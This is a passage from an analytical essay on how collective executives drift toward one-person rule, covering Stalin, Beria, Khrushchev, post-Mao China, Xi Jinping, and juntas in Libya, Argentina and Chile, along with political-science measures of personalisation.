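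The number of directors seems to have mattered less than any of this. They did not deadlock, and Barras, who served throughout, never dominated the rest. Their quarrels resembled those Hamilton predicted for a plural executive, because the losing directors looked for allies in the legislature. Having several members also allowed Sieyès to join the Directory, and it meant that three resignations could shut down the executive. But France's next republic had a single president, who could not dissolve the assembly or stand for a second consecutive term, and changing those rules took three-quarters of the assembly's votes. In December 1851 that president, Bonaparte's nephew Louis-Napoléon, used the army to close the assembly.

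## Collective leadership in the Soviet Union and China

The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, knew how Bonaparte had ended the French Revolution, and many expected any would-be dictator to be a general. They worried about Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army. Joseph Stalin, who ran the party's central office, seemed much less dangerous, but between 1922 and the mid-1930s he turned one seat on a committee of equals into personal rule. Soviet leaders tried to share power after Stalin died in 1953 and again from 1964, and the Chinese Communist Party tried after Mao Zedong's death in 1976.

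The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties both called their system collective leadership. In each, the real executive was the Politburo, a committee of senior party leaders, which the Soviets called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966. Its members had one vote each. In China a smaller Standing Committee of the Politburo usually made the most important decisions. Under the party rules, a party Congress elected a much larger Central Committee, which elected the Politburo's members and could remove them. On paper, this gave each executive an outside enforcer, but most Central Committee members were officials whose careers depended on the leaders they were supposed to supervise.

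### How Stalin used the party's office

In April 1922 the Central Committee made Stalin general secretary. His staff, the Secretariat, kept the files on party officials and helped decide who got which post. This power of appointment worked in a circle:

1. The Secretariat chose or recommended the secretaries who ran the party in the provinces.
2. Those secretaries had great influence over which delegates their provinces sent to the Congress.
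3. The delegates elected the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee elected the Politburo and decided whether the general secretary kept his job.

The historian Robert V. Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". Stalin could gain votes without dismissing anyone, because the Central Committee grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 71 in 1927.

In notes he dictated in the winter of 1922–23, when he was seriously ill, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power, and then proposed moving him to another job. Party leaders read the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin on. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, Stalin's partners in a bloc against Trotsky, defended him. They had turned against him by December 1925, when Kamenev told the party congress that Stalin could not hold the leadership together. The congress backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to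 65. Nearly all the opposition came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev ran the party machine and had chosen the delegates himself.

Stalin then worked with Nikolai Bukharin against Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev. After the party expelled those three in 1927, he turned on Bukharin. The ban on organised factions that the party had adopted under Lenin in 1921 helped him each time, because any minority that met to plan its defence was breaking the rules.

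Stalin had other advantages besides appointments. Gill (2019), in *Dictators and Leadership*, attributes his victories to a mixture of appealing policies, careful selection of delegates and bureaucratic manipulation. Gill finds that the Congress held vigorous debates until 1925 and the Central Committee until the end of the 1920s. By the end of 1930 Stalin's opponents had all left the Politburo. He had won every round by a vote, which makes this an almost pure case of drift toward one-person rule.

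### Did Stalin still have colleagues?

The historian Oleg Khlevniuk divides the history of supreme power in the Soviet Union into "only two periods: oligarchy and dictatorship". He thinks dictatorship existed only under Stalin. The political scientist Milan Svolik quotes this at the start of *And Then There Was One!* (2012), his chapter on how rulers escape their allies' control.

Gill disputes the usual picture of a dictator whose colleagues simply obey out of fear. He distinguishes a "predominant" leader, who is the strongest in the group but works through it, from a "dominant" one, who can override all the others together. He considers Stalin predominant from 1930 to about 1934 and dominant from then on. But he argues that even after 1934 the men around Stalin ran ministries with their own expertise and interests, and fought over budgets. In his last years Stalin was away for months at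 a time, and many decisions never reached him. Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member, remembered wartime meetings at which everyone could speak freely and Stalin often changed his mind.

Mikoyan survived the Terror, and his memories may be kinder than those of the men who died would have been. Of the fifteen people elected to the Politburo in 1934, four were shot and one was demoted in the Terror. After 1934 the Politburo never met more than sixteen times in a year, and in eight of those years it did not meet at all. Stalin decided most matters with whoever he invited to his office. He often spoke last, so the others had to commit themselves before they knew what he wanted.

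Gill and Khlevniuk disagree less than they seem to. Gill shows that Stalin's colleagues could influence his decisions, while Khlevniuk distinguishes collective rule from one-person rule by whether they could stop him. A group that argues about steel production but cannot dismiss its chairman is an advisory council. Gill's evidence helps explain why members might not notice when their group had become only advisory, because the meetings and arguments continued.

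### When the threat of removal stops working

Stalin's colleagues could have removed him fairly easily in 1924, but by 1937 they could hardly have tried. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, modelled how such a change can happen, starting with a ruler who shares power with a group of allies. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that no independent authority can enforce the bargain between them, because such an authority would limit the power they want to keep for themselves. The allies therefore protect themselves by threatening to overthrow the ruler.

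The ruler may try to take more than his share of power, perhaps by putting his own people in charge of the police. His allies can judge his intentions only from signs, such as an unexpected transfer, which may be innocent. If they move against him and fail, they lose their positions and possibly their lives. If they do nothing and he was grabbing power, he becomes stronger, and any later move against him is less likely to succeed.

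Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy as long as the leader's allies would still move against him if they saw strong enough signs that he was grabbing power. After enough unpunished power grabs, their chances of removing him are so poor that they would rather submit, whatever he does. Svolik calls this an established autocracy.

An example with invented numbers shows how the allies lose their chance. Suppose an ally values keeping his share of power at 100, living under an unchecked ruler at 40, and taking part in a failed plot at 0. In any year there is a 30 per cent chance that the ruler is making a grab for power. A suspicious reshuffle follows in 80 per cent of years with a grab and 20 per cent of years without one. An ally who sees a reshuffle should therefore think a grab is 63 per cent likely (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63). Waiting is worth about 62 to him (0.63 × 40 + 0.37 ×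 100), and plotting is worth 100 multiplied by its chance of success. For simplicity, these values stay the same after each grab.

| Unpunished grabs so far | Chance that a plot succeeds | Plot on suspicion? | Plot on proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| One | 55% | No | Yes |
| Three | 35% | No | No |

After one power grab goes unpunished, the allies would still probably win a fight against the ruler, but they will no longer start one on suspicion alone. A ruler who works through appointments seldom gives them proof, so his first grab makes the second one safer. The allies also sometimes plot over harmless reshuffles, which make up 37 per cent of the reshuffles that set off a plot in the top row.

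This example treats the allies as one person, whereas real allies may each wait for someone else to take the risk. Critics of the model also object that insiders usually notice when a ruler promotes loyalists or builds up his own guards. In the 1920s everyone at the top of the party knew who ran the Secretariat, and Lenin had warned of the danger, but Zinoviev and Kamenev misjudged whom Stalin would use his power against. The model can include that kind of uncertainty, but it then attributes the allies' failure less to secrecy than to their focus on the wrong rival.

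Svolik's evidence shows that rulers have most to fear from insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, he counts 303 authoritarian rulers who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them (68 per cent), while popular uprisings removed 11 per cent. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) reports his wider finding that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military. These figures are consistent with the model but don't prove it, because insiders might overthrow a ruler for many reasons besides a suspected power grab.

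### Beria's arrest in 1953

As Stalin lay dying in March 1953, his subordinates divided up the main posts. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Lavrenty Beria became a deputy premier and took over the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which included the political police. Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's central office, and almost nobody expected him to become the dominant leader. Less than four months later the others had Beria arrested.

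The usual explanation is that they disagreed with his policies, especially his supposed willingness to give up on socialism in East Germany. Torigian (2022) argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that personal prestige, compromising material and control of the security forces decided struggles like this one much more than policy or party rules did.

*Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* shows that Beria tried hard to please his colleagues. He released Vyacheslav Molotov's wife from prison and cleared the name of Lazar Kaganovich's dead brother. He telephoned Khrushchev so often that Khrushchev began to wonder why. He also banned torture and proposed other popular reforms, but these made his colleagues more afraid of him. Several of them believed he had used damaging information against them under Stalin, and he had the files and the men to do it again.

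Khrushchev approached the other members separately. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Kliment Voroshilov began by praising Beria so loudly that Khrushchev did not mention the plan. Kaganovich asked who else was in favour and agreed when he heard that there was a majority, though he later denied asking. When the Presidium met on 26 June, army officers were hidden in a nearby room. No official transcript of the meeting has turned up. In one of Khrushchev's versions, he proposed asking the Central Committee to remove Beria from his posts, but Malenkov lost his nerve, skipped the vote and pressed a secret button to summon the officers. In his own draft speech, Malenkov proposed only to move Beria to the oil industry. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who led the officers in, thought that some members suspected him of carrying out a military coup.

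The plotters against Beria ignored their own party's rules. Expelling someone from the Central Committee required a two-thirds vote, and every party member had the right to be present when the party judged his conduct. But they kept Beria in a military bunker while the committee condemned him. They also replaced the chief prosecutor with a more pliable man, and an officer who had helped arrest Beria sat among his judges. The court sentenced him to death that December, and another officer shot him the same day.

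Khrushchev told the Central Committee that Beria would have finished his colleagues if they had revealed their opinion of him any earlier. Khrushchev was probably right that an ordinary vote would have been too dangerous to try, but Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Beria's colleagues acted on suspicion, as in the top row of the table, because they might not have been able to act by the time they had proof.

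Gehlbach and colleagues mention another interpretation, which uses the coalition model already applied to the triumvirs. If four men have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones can safely remove the strongest, because afterwards they keep one another in check. While Stalin is alive, with a strength of 20, nobody dares to move. This fits the events of 1953, but it implies that the remaining leaders should then have left one another alone.

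### The majority that lost in 1957

Khrushchev became first secretary, as the party then called its general secretary, in September 1953. He used the post much as Stalin had, and more than a third of the full members of the Central Committee elected in February 1956 were new. By then Malenkov had lost the premiership. In June 1957 Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich gathered seven of the eleven votes in the Presidium and tried to remove Khrushchev.

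Khrushchev answered that the Central Committee had elected him and only it could dismiss him, which was correct under the party rules. But most of the committee's members were far from Moscow, and the Presidium majority wanted to settle the matter before they arrived. Zhukov, now minister of defence, refused to accept the Presidium's decision and, according to Torigian, used military planes to bring the committee's members to the capital.

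When the Central Committee met, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. He read out the insults they had written on a letter in which a condemned army commander begged for his life. People in the hall shouted "Butchers!" Zhukov did not mention that Khrushchev had also organised mass repression, in Ukraine. The committee expelled the leading plotters from the Presidium.

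Khrushchev had promoted many of the people who rescued him, which supports explanations based on the power of appointment. Torigian puts more weight on Zhukov's prestige and on the choice of which body would decide. The two explanations are compatible, because Khrushchev needed the provincial secretaries both to support him and to reach Moscow. If they had arrived hostile, they would have ended his career. The outside enforcer did overturn a decision of the executive, but it needed the army's help to meet in time, and the man it was judging had promoted many of its members.

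Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov. In 1958 he became premier as well as first secretary, so one person again held the two most important offices. But he let his defeated rivals live. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to Kazakhstan to run a power station. Losing a power struggle now ended a leader's career but not his life, which made plotting less frightening for the people who later turned against Khrushchev.

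### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

Over the next few years, Khrushchev antagonised the officials who had saved him. New party rules in 1961 required a fixed share of committee members to step down at each election. In 1962 he split most provincial party organisations into separate branches for industry and farming, which left many secretaries in charge of only one of the two. He also announced major policies without consulting his colleagues.

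Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, both of whom Khrushchev had promoted, spent months sounding out other leaders. They secured the support of Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, as the political police was now called. In October 1964 they summoned Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea. KGB men guarded the airport, and Semichastny had changed the guards at Khrushchev's homes. The Presidium criticised Khrushchev for two days, and he agreed to retire. This time the plotters had already brought the Central Committee to Moscow, and it approved the decision without a debate.

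Khrushchev had used the power of appointment effectively in 1957, but the people he appointed valued their jobs more than they valued him. He reportedly told Mikoyan that evening that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire. In Svolik's terms, Khrushchev never got beyond a contested autocracy, even though he held both main offices.

### Why Brezhnev's colleagues kept more of their power

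The Central Committee decided in October 1964 that one person should no longer be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev took the party post and Alexei Kosygin became premier. Podgorny became the formal head of state the following year. Each had his own staff and responsibilities, so Brezhnev could not easily run the country without the others.

Brezhnev also gave officials what they had wanted when they turned on Khrushchev. He cancelled the compulsory turnover, reunited the provincial party organisations and mostly left people in their jobs. About four-fifths of the Central Committee's members kept their seats from one Congress to the next. Officials who expected to stay in office had little reason to plot against Brezhnev, but also little reason to help him destroy his colleagues. Brezhnev also had fewer chances to earn gratitude through appointments than Stalin, who had filled many posts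 while the Central Committee was growing fast and had vacancies everywhere after the Terror.

From 1973 the minister of defence, the head of the KGB and the foreign minister all had seats on the Politburo, so the men who controlled the armed forces sat with the party leader and had their own votes. This may have reassured the other members, but it was hardly a safeguard if all three supported him.

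Brezhnev gained power at his colleagues' expense. He promoted old friends from Ukraine, pushed out several rivals and reduced Kosygin's influence. In 1977 he replaced Podgorny as head of state. By then his health was failing, and he increasingly relied on a few senior colleagues. In December 1979 a handful of them persuaded him to send troops into Afghanistan, and the rest of the Politburo signed the decision afterwards. Collective leadership lasted eighteen years, until Brezhnev died in office in 1982, but because senior officials had secure jobs, the leadership grew old and kept putting off difficult decisions. It is hard to say how much of Brezhnev's restraint came from the rules and how much from his character and illness.

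### China after Mao

Mao ruled with colleagues for longer than Stalin did. Eleven of the thirteen members of the 1945 Politburo still had their seats at the start of 1966. They also continued to debate policy, which Gill attributes partly to their standing as revolutionary veterans and partly to Mao's willingness to tolerate disagreement as long as nobody challenged his position. The leadership's stability depended on this tolerance, which nobody could compel Mao to maintain. Nine of the twenty-three Politburo members elected in 1956 lost their places in 1966, when Mao began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his own party. The Politburo later stopped meeting for two years.

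Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, was premier, chairman of the party and head of its Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. In October 1976 he worked with army leaders and the head of the leadership's bodyguard to arrest the Gang of Four, the radicals around Mao's widow. Within a few years he had lost power to Deng Xiaoping.

Deng argued against one-man rule in a speech to the Politburo in August 1980. He said the party had concentrated too much power in its committees, and then in their first secretaries, so that "party leadership" often meant the leadership of one person. He criticised lifelong tenure and leaders who held several posts at once. He blamed Mao's mistakes on the political system as well as on Mao's character. He argued that a good system could restrain bad people, while a bad one could stop good people from doing good or even push them in the wrong direction.

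The argument was serious, but it was also convenient for Deng. Hua held several posts at once, and he gave up the premiership the next month. Deng never became the formal head of the party or the state. He chaired the military commission from 1981, and in 1987 the leadership secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him. He and other party elders pushed out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989.

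In The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022), Torigian argues that Hua was more willing to share power than Deng, who won because of his prestige, above all in the army. He says the evidence contradicts the common scholarly view of this period as a victory for reformers in a party that was learning to share power. At a military celebration in August 1977, the whole crowd stood to applaud a giant portrait of Deng, who had been back at work for less than a month. The party's leaders called the event a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked them for it. Torigian quotes Li Rui, a party elder who favoured reform, as calling Deng "half a Mao Zedong".

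Torigian is persuasive about how Deng won but less helpful about the following two decades, when younger leaders shared power and handed it over on a timetable.

### Age limits, term limits and the old guard

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms of five years. The general secretary and the chairman of the military commission held the real power, and only custom limited their terms. By 2002 an informal rule also barred anyone aged 68 or over from starting a new term on the Politburo. Hu Jintao took over the party from Jiang Zemin that year, although Jiang chaired the military commission until 2004. Hu gave up both posts to Xi Jinping in 2012.

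The World, an American news programme, summarises an argument by Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert that an "old guard" of retired leaders and party elders enforced these norms. A new leader is less likely to break up a power-sharing arrangement while such people have the connections and experience to restrain him. They can do this through a formal council or through the loyalty of people they once promoted, but they have to trust one another enough to act together. On this account, elders restrained Jiang and then Hu. By 2012 they were old or retired, and Hu was too unpopular to take their place, so Xi faced much weaker supervision.

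This explains why the same norms held for one leader but not the next, which the written rules cannot explain. But Leber and his co-authors have only three successions as evidence, all in one country. Jiang was also still alive and influential in 2012, so his generation had not disappeared. Many senior people may instead have wanted a stronger leader after Hu and given Xi more power than they later thought wise. The old guard was in any case a dangerous enforcer, as the fall of two general secretaries in the 1980s shows, and it could last only if each retiring leader was strong enough to join it.

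### Xi Jinping and the generals

Xi began a huge anti-corruption campaign soon after taking office. Leber and his co-authors regard it as a result of his power rather than its cause. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency is largely ceremonial, so the change gave Xi little new authority. It mattered because he had publicly announced that he might stay and nobody had stopped him.

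At the party congress in October 2022, Xi began a third term as general secretary and filled the rest of the Standing Committee with his allies. He now followed the age rule only when he wanted to. Premier Li Keqiang and another senior leader, Wang Yang, left the leadership at 67, although the rule would have let them stay. General Zhang Youxia, who was over the age limit at 72, kept his Politburo seat.

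The congress also gave Xi six colleagues on the Central Military Commission. Over the next few years he removed most of them:

- Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him the following June.
- Miao Hua, who supervised political loyalty and promotions in the armed forces, was suspended in November 2024.
- The party expelled Miao and He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, in October 2025.
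- In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who ran the military's anti-corruption body. The army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman final responsibility for the armed forces.

A ruler who can remove his most senior generals without provoking a coup seems to have reached what Svolik calls established autocracy. But Xi had chosen or kept all of these men, and Zhang Youxia's father had fought alongside Xi's. If Xi removed them because he feared them, years of controlling appointments had not given him generals he could trust. Corruption in weapons purchasing is also a plausible reason for some of the removals, and the party has published too little evidence for outsiders to tell which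 explanation fits which general.

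## Military juntas and the statistics of power concentration since 1946

A junta is a group of officers who govern together after a coup. Many juntas consist of the heads of the army, navy and air force, so each member commands his own troops, as few Politburo members ever did. This should make members hard to push aside, but juntas have ended in very different ways. There have been enough dictatorships since 1946 for political scientists to look for statistical patterns.

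### Libya's council of twelve

In September 1969 a group of young army officers overthrew the king of Libya. Twelve of them formed a Revolutionary Command Council, with Muammar Gaddafi as chairman. Its membership hardly changed for about six years, and Gaddafi seemed to be losing power. In 1972 he gave the premiership to another member, Major Jallud. In 1974 he gave up his last administrative duties to work on revolutionary theory, but he remained commander-in-chief of the armed forces.

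In 1975 some members of Libya's Revolutionary Command Council joined other officers in a failed coup against Muammar Gaddafi. Gaddafi cut the council to five members, set up a more compliant General People's Congress and abolished the council in 1977. He began to fill sensitive army and security posts with men from his own tribe, and later with relatives. In 1980 an air force unit at Tobruk rebelled, and he needed East German advisers to defeat it. He then built up armed revolutionary committees and new guard units to balance the regular army. He ruled until 2011, when rebels killed him in a civil war.

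Gaddafi's colleagues had come to power through one army, which he commanded. None of them had a separate service to defend his seat, and no court or assembly could protect those who lost.

### Argentina's three equal shares

In March 1976 the commanders of Argentina's three services, General Jorge Videla, Admiral Emilio Massera and Brigadier Orlando Agosti, overthrew President Isabel Perón. Their founding act, included in the Junta Militar's *Documentos Básicos* (1978), gave political power to the junta, dissolved Congress and removed the Supreme Court's judges. The junta would appoint the president. It was also called the Supreme Organ of the Nation, according to *Las Actas de la Junta Militar*, a study of its secret minutes.

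The junta chose Videla as president. He gave up his army command and his seat on the junta in 1978 but remained president until 1981. His successor, Roberto Viola, lasted about nine months before the junta replaced him with Leopoldo Galtieri, who kept command of the army. The armed services also divided the government's posts among themselves, which García Holgado calls the 33 per cent rule in *Construyendo instituciones autoritarias*.

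No Argentine commander came close to Gaddafi's position, because each service kept its own troops and its own share of the state. But the same arrangement made it hard to agree on policy. Massera had his own political plan, and the services never established the new political order they had promised. García Holgado contrasts this with Chile, where the military government wrote a constitution and put it into effect. He traces the difference partly to the rules each government adopted at the start.

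Dividing power among the services did not restrain their violence. They tortured and killed prisoners in secret centres, and *Las Actas de la Junta Militar* puts the number of known centres at about 340. When a civilian court tried nine former commanders in 1985, it refused to hold the members of each junta jointly responsible and judged each man by what his own service had done. Videla and Massera received life sentences, while Agosti received four and a half years. Hamilton had warned that the members of a plural executive could hide behind one another, and the court had trouble deciding who was responsible for what, even after a careful trial.

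Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Galtieri had become president with the support of the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, who had long wanted to take the islands. After Britain recaptured them in June, the army forced Galtieri out, and the navy and air force withdrew from the junta for several months. The last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, handed power to an elected government in December 1983. The services had shared power for more than seven years without a usurpation, and the war they had chosen together ended their rule.

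### Chile's president and the unanimity rule

The junta that overthrew President Salvador Allende of Chile in September 1973 consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. They made the army's commander, General Augusto Pinochet, their chairman. At first the chairmanship was mostly a matter of protocol, and there was talk of rotating the presidency. Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* describes in detail how that idea ended.

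In June 1974 Chile's junta adopted Decree-Law 527, which required all four members to agree to any law or constitutional change but gave executive power to the junta's president. *El Estatuto Jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno* (1974), a law-journal commentary that strongly supported the coup, argued that lawmaking suits a group because it requires an exchange of ideas, but that executive work is effective only if one man drives it and takes responsibility. Hamilton had argued much the same in 1788.

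The statute still gave the other three some influence over the executive:

- Pinochet could issue regulations and conduct foreign relations alone.
- He had to hear his colleagues' views before he appointed judges or deployed the armed forces, but he could ignore their advice.
- He needed their agreement to appoint ministers, governors and ambassadors.

Pinochet could not appoint ministers and governors without his colleagues, but he could dismiss them alone because they kept their posts only while they had the president's confidence.

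After reading verbatim minutes of the Chilean junta's meetings, Barros concluded that the dictatorship "was not personalist". Most accounts describe it as one-man rule, in which Pinochet used promotions and retirements to remove rivals in the army and the junta merely approved his decisions. Barros held the same view when he began his research. In the early 1990s a retired official showed him the bound minutes, and for three months lent him volumes every few days.

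According to Barros, Pinochet tried to combine executive and lawmaking power in the years before the 1980 constitution, but the commanders of the navy and air force stopped him. The constitution therefore left the junta unchanged, which made it seem intended only to keep Pinochet in office. But it also restricted the junta's power to amend the constitution and set up a court that could overrule the junta. In October 1988 the junta had to put its candidate for the next presidential term, Pinochet, to a popular vote, and he lost with about 44 per cent. Fernando Matthei, then the air force commander, later said that Pinochet asked the other commanders for emergency powers that night and they refused. Military rule ended in March 1990.

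Barros's argument is convincing for lawmaking, but less so for the rest of government. The secret police reported to Pinochet. Unanimity also protected him, since his colleagues could not reduce his legal powers without his vote. It did not save General Gustavo Leigh, Matthei's predecessor, who had opposed Pinochet most openly. In July 1978 the other three members declared Leigh unable to continue, and most of the air force's generals left with him. But Leigh's seat belonged to the air force, so Pinochet could not give it to one of his own army officers, and Matthei later opposed Pinochet too.

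Barros also shows that no court restrained the junta's four members when they agreed. They agreed on repression, and the dictatorship killed more than 3,000 people.

The Chilean minutes are better evidence than anything comparable from Argentina. In 2013 workers cleaning a basement at Argentina's air force headquarters found the junta's minutes. The Ministerio de Defensa's *Actas de la Dictadura* reproduces them and explains that secretaries from all three services drew them up. They list the subjects of each meeting but do not record the discussion word for word, so it is harder to tell who opposed whom. If the Argentine junta looks simpler than the Chilean one, that may only be because it is less well documented.

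### Measuring personal rule

Personalisation occurs when a ruler gains control at the expense of the group that brought him to power. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measure it with eight yes-or-no indicators for each year of a dictator's rule. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, describes these indicators.

| Security forces | Party and government |
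|---|---|
| The ruler personally controls the security services | Access to high office depends on loyalty to him |
| He promotes loyal officers or retires others | He has created a new party to support him |
| He has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to him | He chooses the party's executive committee |
| He imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial | The committee is absent or approves whatever he decides |

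A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. It works like a model for marking an exam whose questions vary in difficulty. Doing something that only very dominant rulers do points to a higher score. An earlier system put each regime into a single category, such as military, party or personal, for its whole life. The new scores can show change within a regime, such as Libya's move from collegial to personal rule under Gaddafi.

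Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the indicators to study the order of the steps by which 466 dictators took power from their allies. Most began with appointments. For 139, the first step in controlling the armed forces was to promote loyal officers, usually in their first year. Only seven began with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. More rulers purged as a second step, about six years after the first, and they lasted sixteen years on average. This does not prove that waiting made them safer, because a ruler has to survive several years before he can take a second step.

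Of the 466 dictators, 93 took none of these steps, so about four-fifths took at least one. This is not the rate at which juntas turned into personal rule, because the 466 include kings and party leaders, and a single loyal promotion counts as a step. It does suggest that only a minority of dictators leave their allies' power entirely alone. Most of that minority did not last long. Leonid Brezhnev ruled for eighteen years and Sangoulé Lamizana of Burkina Faso for fourteen, but the other 91 lasted 2.7 years on average.

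Brezhnev's inclusion also shows a weakness in the measure, since none of the power he gained at his colleagues' expense counted towards the eight indicators. Gradual drift inside a committee can be hard to capture with yes-or-no questions.

### Bargaining with colleagues one at a time

*How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, starts its analysis with the "seizure group", the people who oust the old government, plus their organised supporters. The group's habits tend to carry over into the new regime. Officers, for example, are used to a chain of command, so they usually choose the highest-ranking among them as dictator. But many officers also have weapons and soldiers, so they can threaten to remove him, which gives him a reason to consult them.

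A ruler will consult his officers only if he fears a coup and believes that consulting them will secure their support. A general in a disciplined army can promise that support, but in a new or divided army his juniors may stage a coup without him, so the ruler gains little by listening to him.

Geddes and her colleagues find that a ruler concentrates power more easily when the group that seized power with him is divided. Its members cannot coordinate to stop him, and he can bargain with each separately. Suppose he needs the support of any two of his four colleagues. If the four negotiate together, they can insist on approving every senior appointment. If they distrust one another, he can offer a ministry to the first two who accept. Each man settles for less because he worries that someone else will take the offer.

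Argentina and Chile had long-established armed services with their own hierarchies, while the Libyan council consisted of young officers who had just overthrown the existing order. The theory fits those differences, although three countries are too few to test it. It also fits Kaire's argument in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022) that allies who are not cohesive can lose their influence even where dictators share power widely. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) returns to the question of why powerful allies fail to resist.

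### What follows a failed coup

Cohesion changes slowly, so it does not explain why a ruler's power sometimes jumps within a few months. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point to failed coups, which they and a third researcher have studied using data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. Like other critics of Svolik's model, the three think that allies usually notice a power grab, so a ruler needs a moment when those allies cannot or will not react.

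A failed coup gives a ruler an opportunity to concentrate power. The plotters have revealed themselves, so he can remove them. Those who stayed loyal have seen how close another faction came to replacing them all, and may prefer a stronger ruler to the risk of losing everything. The attempt has also frightened the ruler, which gives him a reason to act quickly.

The average dictator's score rises by 0.06 in a year when he survives a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one. A statistical model that allows for differences between leaders predicts a rise from about 0.37 just before a failed coup to 0.50 two years later. Nearly all the increase comes from the security-force indicators, and the party indicators change much less.

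These figures alone do not show that the failed coup caused the increase, because nobody can observe the same ruler without the coup. The researchers therefore used the synthetic control method, which combines other rulers into a substitute for him. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that his score was steady at 0.30 before the coup, while one comparison ruler scored 0.20 and another 0.45. Neither matches him alone, but an average weighted 60 per cent to the first and 40 per cent to the second is also 0.30. If this average matches his score for several years before the coup, its later path is an estimate of what his score would have been without the coup.

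One study compared 23 rulers who survived a coup attempt with substitutes built from 39 others who faced a successful coup but no failed one. The researchers chose this group because they reasoned that luck often decides which coups succeed. A year after the failed coup, the survivors scored 0.06 higher than their substitutes, more than six times the usual yearly rise.

Some individual increases were much larger.

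| Ruler | Failed coup | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houari Boumédiène, Algeria | December 1967 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone | March 1971 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Iraq | June 1973 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Mathieu Kérékou, Benin | January 1975 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

These cases are not typical, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the effect. The evidence is also weaker over longer periods, where the estimates are still positive but mostly not statistically significant by the usual standard. Rulers who survive coups may have been stronger to begin with, and luck cannot explain all of the difference. One of the eight indicators is a purge of officers, a likely response to a failed coup, but the effect remained when the researchers left purges out. They found no similar jump after failed assassinations or the start of civil wars.

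In Algeria, Boumédiène took power in 1965 at the head of a 26-member Council of the Revolution. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who took over command of the army from him, led a faction that came to outnumber Boumédiène's on the council. In June 1967 Boumédiène stopped convening the council and made decisions in the cabinet, where he had a majority. That December he dismissed or reassigned five council members, and a few days later Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, but loyal air force units and police stopped them. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took direct command of the armed forces. By 1970 the council had only 14 members.

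In Algeria, then, the drift provoked the coup. Across the study's whole sample, by contrast, scores rose after failed coups and not before them. But none of the eight indicators records whether a ruling military council still meets, so the scores could miss what Zbiri was reacting to.

Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports 236 successful coups and 235 failed ones in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014. The threat of a coup may persuade a ruler to share power, but about half of attempts fail, and a failed coup usually leaves the ruler's remaining colleagues worse off than if nobody had tried.

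### Successors and real posts for rivals

Meng looks for safeguards that work without a coup. A party or a legislature is not enough, since between 1946 and 2008 dictatorships had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time and a legislature 85 per cent of the time. She argues that rulers are constrained by giving particular rivals real power, above all as vice president or minister of defence. A rival in such a post can build a following of his own. Everyone unhappy with the ruler also knows whom to support, which solves part of the coordination problem that Geddes and her colleagues describe.

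After independence, Tanzania and Guinea both had a founding president, a single party and regular elections. In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere regularly filled the main cabinet posts and seldom changed his vice president. The constitution eventually limited presidents to two terms and named the vice president as successor if the president died. Nyerere retired in 1985, and Ali Hassan Mwinyi took over peacefully. The same party has governed ever since.

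Guinea's constitution had no term limit and no clear rules for succession. President Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister vacant for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. Touré died in 1984 after emergency heart surgery. Before the politicians could settle on a successor, the army seized power, dissolved the party and the legislature, and abolished the constitution.

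The comparison is good evidence that a regime with a known successor can outlive its ruler. It is weaker evidence that the rules restrained Nyerere, because he had led the country since 1961 and the two-term limit dates only from 1984. Meng also argues that popular founding presidents seldom accept such constraints, and Nyerere was one. Perhaps he chose to share power, and the constitution reflected that choice more than it constrained him.

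Even a real post did not guarantee that a rival could restrain the leader in Algeria. Zbiri's command of the army was the kind of position Meng has in mind, and it made him strong enough to attack Boumédiène but not to win. In Chile, three such rivals had separate forces and could block Pinochet by refusing to sign, which was much safer than sending tanks.

### Why these figures leave out democracies

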